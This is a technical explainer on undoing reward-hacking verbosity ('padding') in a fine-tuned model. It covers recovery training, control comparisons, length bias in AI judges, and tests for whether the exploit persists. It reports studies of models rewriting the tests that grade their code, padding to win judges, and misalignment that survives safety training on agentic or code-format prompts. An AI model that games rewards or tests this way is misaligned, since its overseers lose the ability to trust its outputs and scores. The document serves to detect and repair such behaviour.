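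### DeepSeek-R1 as a large-scale precedent

The Chinese company DeepSeek combined several of these ideas when it built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. Its first attempt, R1-Zero, used reinforcement learning without any SFT beforehand. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning.
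2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with an added reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance.
3. SFT on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. To collect the reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled answers from the second-stage model and discarded those that were wrong or hard to read.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning, which used answer checks for reasoning and preference reward models for general requests.

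The third stage resembles SIL and the filtering method in IR3, since all three turn a trained policy's outputs into examples for SFT. But DeepSeek applied this SFT to the original base model instead of the second-stage policy, so the new model learned only the habits that remained in the filtered examples.

R1 is a looser precedent for the Thai recovery pass. Its main reward was for correct answers, its supervised stage used 80 times as many examples as the Thai pass, and more reinforcement learning followed. Fatemi and colleagues still found repetition, irrelevant code and several languages in R1's reasoning after all four training stages.

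### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the developer has available and which gains the policy must keep. No study has compared all of these methods on the same padded policy, so the table is only a starting point for choosing one.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples are available and reinforcement learning is finished | A short recovery pass | Loss of new abilities if the pass runs too long |
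| Clean examples are available and reinforcement learning is still to come | A mixed loss, or SSIL if the mixed loss becomes unstable | Some padding remains, or the policy learns less from the reward |
| An earlier fluent checkpoint is available, but clean examples are not | Mixing token scores, then on-policy distillation if that isn't enough | Real gains disappear along with the padding |
| An answer checker is available | A second reinforcement stage on problems that the model sometimes solves | Small losses in accuracy |
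| The reward is repairable and the developer has examples of padding | Retraining against the repaired reward | Loss of useful detail, or a shift to another bias |
| The policy has valuable gains and still writes some clean outputs | SFT on its own filtered outputs | The filter misses faults, or few examples remain for hard prompts |

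## Checking what the recovery kept and what it removed

A repaired model can beat the first-stage model even if reinforcement learning taught it nothing useful, because the recovery pass also gives it extra supervised training. To separate the two effects, the developer needs four models:

- the first-stage model, after the initial SFT
- the extra-epoch model, which is the first-stage model after the same recovery pass but no reinforcement learning
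- the padded model, after reinforcement learning but before recovery
- the repaired model, after both

The extra-epoch model should use the same examples, batch size and learning rate as the recovery pass. Training it takes little compute because it skips the most compute-intensive stage.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Padded against first-stage | What reinforcement learning did, both good and bad |
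| Extra-epoch against first-stage | What more SFT does by itself |
| Repaired against padded | What the recovery pass changed in the padded policy |
| Repaired against extra-epoch | What remains of reinforcement learning after the repair |

The last comparison matters most. If the repaired and extra-epoch models are equally good, the developer can skip reinforcement learning altogether.

### A repair that loses half the gain

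In this invented example, someone listed the main facts in each news article and counted how many appear correctly in each model's title.

| Model | Average length in characters | Facts stated correctly | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage | 165 | 60% | 3.2 |
| Extra-epoch | 162 | 62% | 3.3 |
| Padded | 530 | 80% | 2.2 |
| Repaired | 168 | 72% | 3.3 |

The repair restored length and fluency. Reinforcement learning raised the meaning score by 20 points before the repair (80 − 60) but by only 10 after it (72 − 62), so the repair removed half the gain.

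Comparing the repaired model directly with the first-stage or padded model would misstate how much the recovery kept and removed. The repaired model scores 12 points higher than the first-stage model, but 2 of those points come from the extra epoch. It scores 8 points lower than the padded model, which understates the loss because the recovery pass should have added 2 points.

The missing facts may not fit in a title of normal length. To check, the developer can cut the padded titles off at 168 characters and count the facts again. If the shortened titles contain about 72% of the facts, the repaired model does as well in the same space. If they still contain 80%, the repair removed facts that the model could fit in that space. Cutting titles off mid-sentence is crude, so the comparison is worth repeating on a task that allows longer outputs, such as translating a long passage.

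The estimated loss combines the errors of four averages, so a precise estimate takes many titles. If the share of correct facts varies between titles with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the estimated loss is 6 points with 100 separate titles per model and about 0.8 points with 5,000. Scoring all four models on the same titles usually reduces the error further. Only repeated training runs can show how much the result depends on the random seed.

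### The Thai study's missing controls

Su and colleagues trained three of these four models, all but the extra-epoch one, and never gave all three the same test. They had the judge compare titles from the first-stage and repaired models, gave the padded model separate scores for entities, events and style, and left it out of the long-translation test. The study therefore can't show how much of the gain in meaning survived the recovery pass.

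Some of its conclusions still hold. Su and colleagues measured the padding before recovery directly, so that finding is certain. The judge's preference for the repaired titles is also too large to be sampling error, since a win rate of 72.3% over 5,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.6 points. But the extra epoch could account for part of that preference.

The extra epoch is a much less likely explanation for the better long translations. Three epochs of SFT on short titles had made long translations less complete and barely raised their entity score, so a fourth epoch on the same titles would hardly explain why the repaired model scored much higher on both measures. Reinforcement learning probably taught the model something about meaning that survived the repair, though it is uncertain how much this helped.

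The evidence that the pass returned titles to a normal length is indirect, because Su and colleagues report no output length for the repaired model. The judge's instructions specified concise titles, so 500-character titles would probably have lost more often. But titles still 50% longer than the references might have won just as often, especially if they covered more of the source.

Every result except length and BLEU comes from AI judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six datasets. One of them was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge that compared the Thai titles. On three of the datasets, the judges generally became less accurate as the outputs got longer. The relationship varied on the other three, so the finding is a reason to be cautious about the long translations' scores but doesn't show that they are wrong.

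### Judging quality apart from length

Length can inflate an AI judge's scores even when the judge rates meaning, fluency and style separately. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, found that scores rose with length on every quality dimension it examined. A high score for completeness or factual accuracy can therefore partly reflect length.

The simplest remedy is to compare only outputs of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026), which trains language models for clinical use, compared one of its models with MedGemma-27B on 516 questions. The model won 58.8% of comparisons under one AI judge and 52.8% under another. On pairs whose lengths were within 20% of each other, it won 56.9% and 48.1%, so its lead under the second judge disappeared. A model built on EuroLLM-22B won 59.0% of all comparisons with its original version but only 45.5% of those with similar lengths.

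Matching by length can discard most of the data. In four of *MeditronFO*'s comparisons, only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length, and even 50 pairs leave a standard error of about 7 points. Matching suits a comparison between titles from the repaired and extra-epoch models, which should have similar lengths, but it will leave few usable pairs for the padded model.

A length-controlled win rate keeps all the pairs and estimates the effect of length statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit the judge's choices with

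P(model wins) = logistic(a + φ × tanh(d / s) + c × γ(x))

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The first term, a, is the difference in quality between the model and a baseline. In the second, d is the difference in length for this prompt, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ is the strength of length's effect on the judge. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. The last term allows for prompts that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline. The length-controlled win rate is the average over prompts of

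logistic(a + c × γ(x))

which is the predicted win rate if both outputs had the same length.

For example, suppose a = 0.2, φ = 1, the prompt term is zero, and the model's output is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted win rate is logistic(0.2 + 0.76), or 72%. Without the length term, it is 55%.

When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the rank correlation with human votes across chatbots from 0.94 to 0.98. Length still affects the corrected score, however. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the length it asked for. A lead of two or three points in length-controlled win rate is therefore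 weak evidence of better content.

The formula works badly when a model's titles are severely padded. If the padded titles average 370 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 100, then tanh(d / s) is close to 1 for almost every prompt, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from a constant difference in quality. Dubois and colleagues also add a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute such a difference to quality first. The length-controlled win rate could therefore still include much of the padding's advantage.

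That penalty guards against the opposite problem, in which bad outputs are also short and the regression attributes their losses to length. In one test, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left unchanged those that did well at about the baseline's length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. A recovery pass that runs too long could cause a milder version of this problem by leaving some titles both short and incomplete.

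*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that length control changes the overall win rate but not the individual verdicts. In one of Weng and colleagues' evaluations, it lowered their policy's score on hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30 with the same answers and judgments. Someone who reads individual verdicts to learn what a judge favors will still see its preference for longer answers.

People can check both the outputs and the AI judge. Thai readers can rate fluency without seeing the Chinese source, so they don't accidentally reward coverage. Rating meaning requires people who read both languages. About 200 comparisons give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, but even a small sample can reveal a strong bias in the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, two people compared 30 pairs of answers with and without markdown formatting and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four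 of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

Factual checks are the least subjective. Before seeing any output, an evaluator lists the names, numbers and events in each source, then counts how many the title states correctly, how many it gets wrong, and how many of the title's claims the source doesn't support. The count of correct facts still favors long titles, so it should be reported with the average length and the number of unsupported claims.

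### Whether the exploit is gone or hidden

Good titles on held-out examples show that the model no longer pads that kind of title. The recovery pass may have removed the habit or suppressed it only on prompts that resemble the recovery data. The most closely related experiments study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts.

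A few clean examples can reverse much of this misbehavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers on the standard test to 0.1%, while a similar number of correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to normal after 180 updates. The model retrained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health answers. Clean examples of the original task seem to undo the training more thoroughly than clean examples of a different task.

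A difference in length between training examples can make a repair look more durable than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, so the apparent durability had come largely from the difference in length.

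Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked directly for hidden misbehavior. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard questions, but were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code data. The rate with that prompt was only 0.41%, and the clearest problems appeared on two of the eight questions, but the original GPT-4o had a rate of zero.

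Dubiński and colleagues also describe a larger effect, which MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025. MacDiarmid's team took models that had learned to exploit their rewards during reinforcement learning and gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared on similar chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

### How far this applies to padding

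These percentages are weak evidence of how much padding a recovery pass would leave. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking classifies verbosity as exploitation of a surface feature and puts tampering with tests or tools in a separate class. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models that could rewrite the tests that graded their code, and found a difference inside the models too. An internal direction representing shortcuts ranked a random cheating output above a random honest one 97% of the time. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style did so only 51% to 57% of the time, barely better than chance. A repair that works on test rewriting may therefore not affect whatever produces padding.

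The general concern does carry over, because SFT changes a model most reliably on inputs similar to its examples. The Thai study faced less risk, since its padding arose on the same task the recovery examples covered, writing titles for Chinese news. A chat model is at greater risk because it may learn to pad on thousands of kinds of request while a small recovery set covers only a few. Padding is easier to find than rare harmful advice, though, since counting characters in responses to a varied set of prompts will usually reveal it.

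### New prompts and longer inputs

The developer should test the model on prompts that are closer to the reinforcement learning data than to the recovery data, and on prompts that resemble neither. For the Thai model, these could be articles from the reinforcement stage, requests for summaries or answers instead of titles, and differently worded instructions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measures reward hacking this way on coding tasks, using several system prompts. Its unprotected model hacked in 49.8% of responses when the system prompt matched training.

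A simple measure of hidden padding is the share of the extra length that remains after the repair:

(repaired − extra-epoch) / (padded − extra-epoch)

In the invented example, the share of extra length that remains in titles is (168 − 162) / (530 − 162), or about 2%. Suppose that, when asked for summaries, the extra-epoch model writes 400 characters, the padded model 900 and the repaired model 650. Half of the extra length remains in the summaries, so the pass has largely suppressed padding in titles without fully removing it elsewhere. The developer still has to read some summaries, because the additional 250 characters could be useful content.

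Grouping the sources by length and plotting output length and correct facts for each group can reveal two faults that appear on longer sources. If the repaired model's outputs grow much faster with source length than the extra-epoch model's do, the padding may be returning. If they hardly grow at all, the model may have learned from short titles to stop early everywhere.

### Resuming reinforcement learning

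Another test is to restart reinforcement learning briefly from the repaired model, using the old reward, and see how soon padding returns. Some padding should return because the reward still favors it, so the test compares the repaired model with the extra-epoch model under identical training. If the repaired model reaches 250 characters in 50 updates and the extra-epoch model takes 300 updates, the recovery pass has probably left some of the exploit in place.

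Results on coding tasks give this test some support. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that did not exploit a flawed reward at first, and found that SFT on data containing examples of the exploit gave them a tendency toward it that affected later reinforcement learning. A padded model has had far more practice with its exploit than those models had after SFT.

A few leftover long titles could make padding return sooner. Suppose that, for a given article, 95% of the repaired model's titles average 160 characters and 5% average 530, each group with a standard deviation of 50. The overall variance is about 9,000, compared with 2,500 for a model that writes only the shorter kind. Under the earlier formula for a small bonus per token, length rises in proportion to this variance, so the repaired model would start lengthening its titles about 3.6 times as fast as the other model. Sampling many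 titles per article will reveal such leftovers before a training run.

A single short run can be misleading. *SimHack* (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and found that the timing of hacking depended on the training settings and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. Sampling more outputs per prompt made hacking start sooner, and ordering the prompts from easy to hard made hacking worse. Both models therefore need to be trained with the same settings and prompt order, across several random seeds.

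The run also has to continue past the first period without padding. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests in the first 10 steps, mostly failed, and went back to solving the problems honestly. After about step 25, they started rewriting the tests again, this time with a method that worked. This happened in all five random seeds for each model. With easier problems, one of the two models never went back to cheating, because it could earn enough reward honestly. Padding may likewise return more slowly when the model can still raise its score by improving the content.

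A model's slowness to resume padding is reassuring only if the model can still learn other behaviors. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) finds that heavy SFT can leave a model less able to improve in later reinforcement learning. The extra-epoch model partly controls for this because it has had the same amount of SFT. The developer can also resume training with a reward for something unrelated to length, such as including a required phrase, and check that both models learn it equally fast.

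### Forgetting other abilities

Both reinforcement learning and recovery can damage abilities that the task doesn't use. Su and colleagues tested their Thai models only on titles and translation, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. The developer can check by running a fixed set of general tests on the base model and all four others. For the Thai model, these might cover question answering in Chinese and English, following instructions, and Thai conversation. A drop in scores from the first-stage model to the padded one comes from reinforcement learning, while any further drop in the repaired model comes from the recovery pass. Testing the extra-epoch model shows whether the same SFT would have caused that further drop anyway.

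Recovery is probably the riskier stage per update. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning across several datasets and model families and found that SFT caused more forgetting. SFT usually needed a high learning rate to do well on the target task, and that often came with severe forgetting. A lower rate caused less forgetting but never reached the same performance, even with more epochs. A recovery pass may avoid some of this trade-off because it reteaches a form that the model learned before.

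Fine-tuning can improve one skill while badly damaging another. In *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training agents in several stages, one fine-tuning method raised a search score from 25.0 to 38.0 but reduced instruction following from 84.8 to 53.6. Improvement on the training task can also hide such losses. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on an arithmetic card game and tested it on a version with changed card values. Success on the changed version peaked at 17.52% early in supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 8.97%, while performance on the original game kept improving.

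*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that fitting the style of a new task can change a model's earlier decisions about meaning, even when every training example is correct. The proof covers only a simple model that outputs one token, but it describes a plausible way that a training pass aimed at style could affect content.

SFT does not always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that SFT caused more forgetting overall, but its fine-tuned Qwen3 model beat the reinforcement-learning models on a hard science test that was not part of training. The training examples came from a larger Qwen3 model and suited the smaller one well. A Gemma model trained on the same examples forgot much more. This is a reason to prefer recovery examples close to what the model would write at its best, such as its own clean outputs.

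If the recovery pass erases too much, the developer can restrict which weights it changes. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* found that reinforcement learning changed the weights much less than SFT did, and that its changes were more fragile. Undoing a random half of the reinforcement learning changes lowered average accuracy from 35.5% to 29.9%, while undoing half of the SFT changes lowered it from 29.3% to 28.4%. The paper proposes freezing the weights that reinforcement learning changed most and training only on tokens the model is uncertain about.

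That remedy was designed for math, where the developer wants to keep everything that reinforcement learning taught. A padded policy learned coverage and padding in the same stage, perhaps in the same weights, so freezing those weights could preserve both. Skipping the tokens the model is confident about has a similar drawback. A padded model may be very confident that a title should continue where it ought to end, so the ending token should always stay in the loss.
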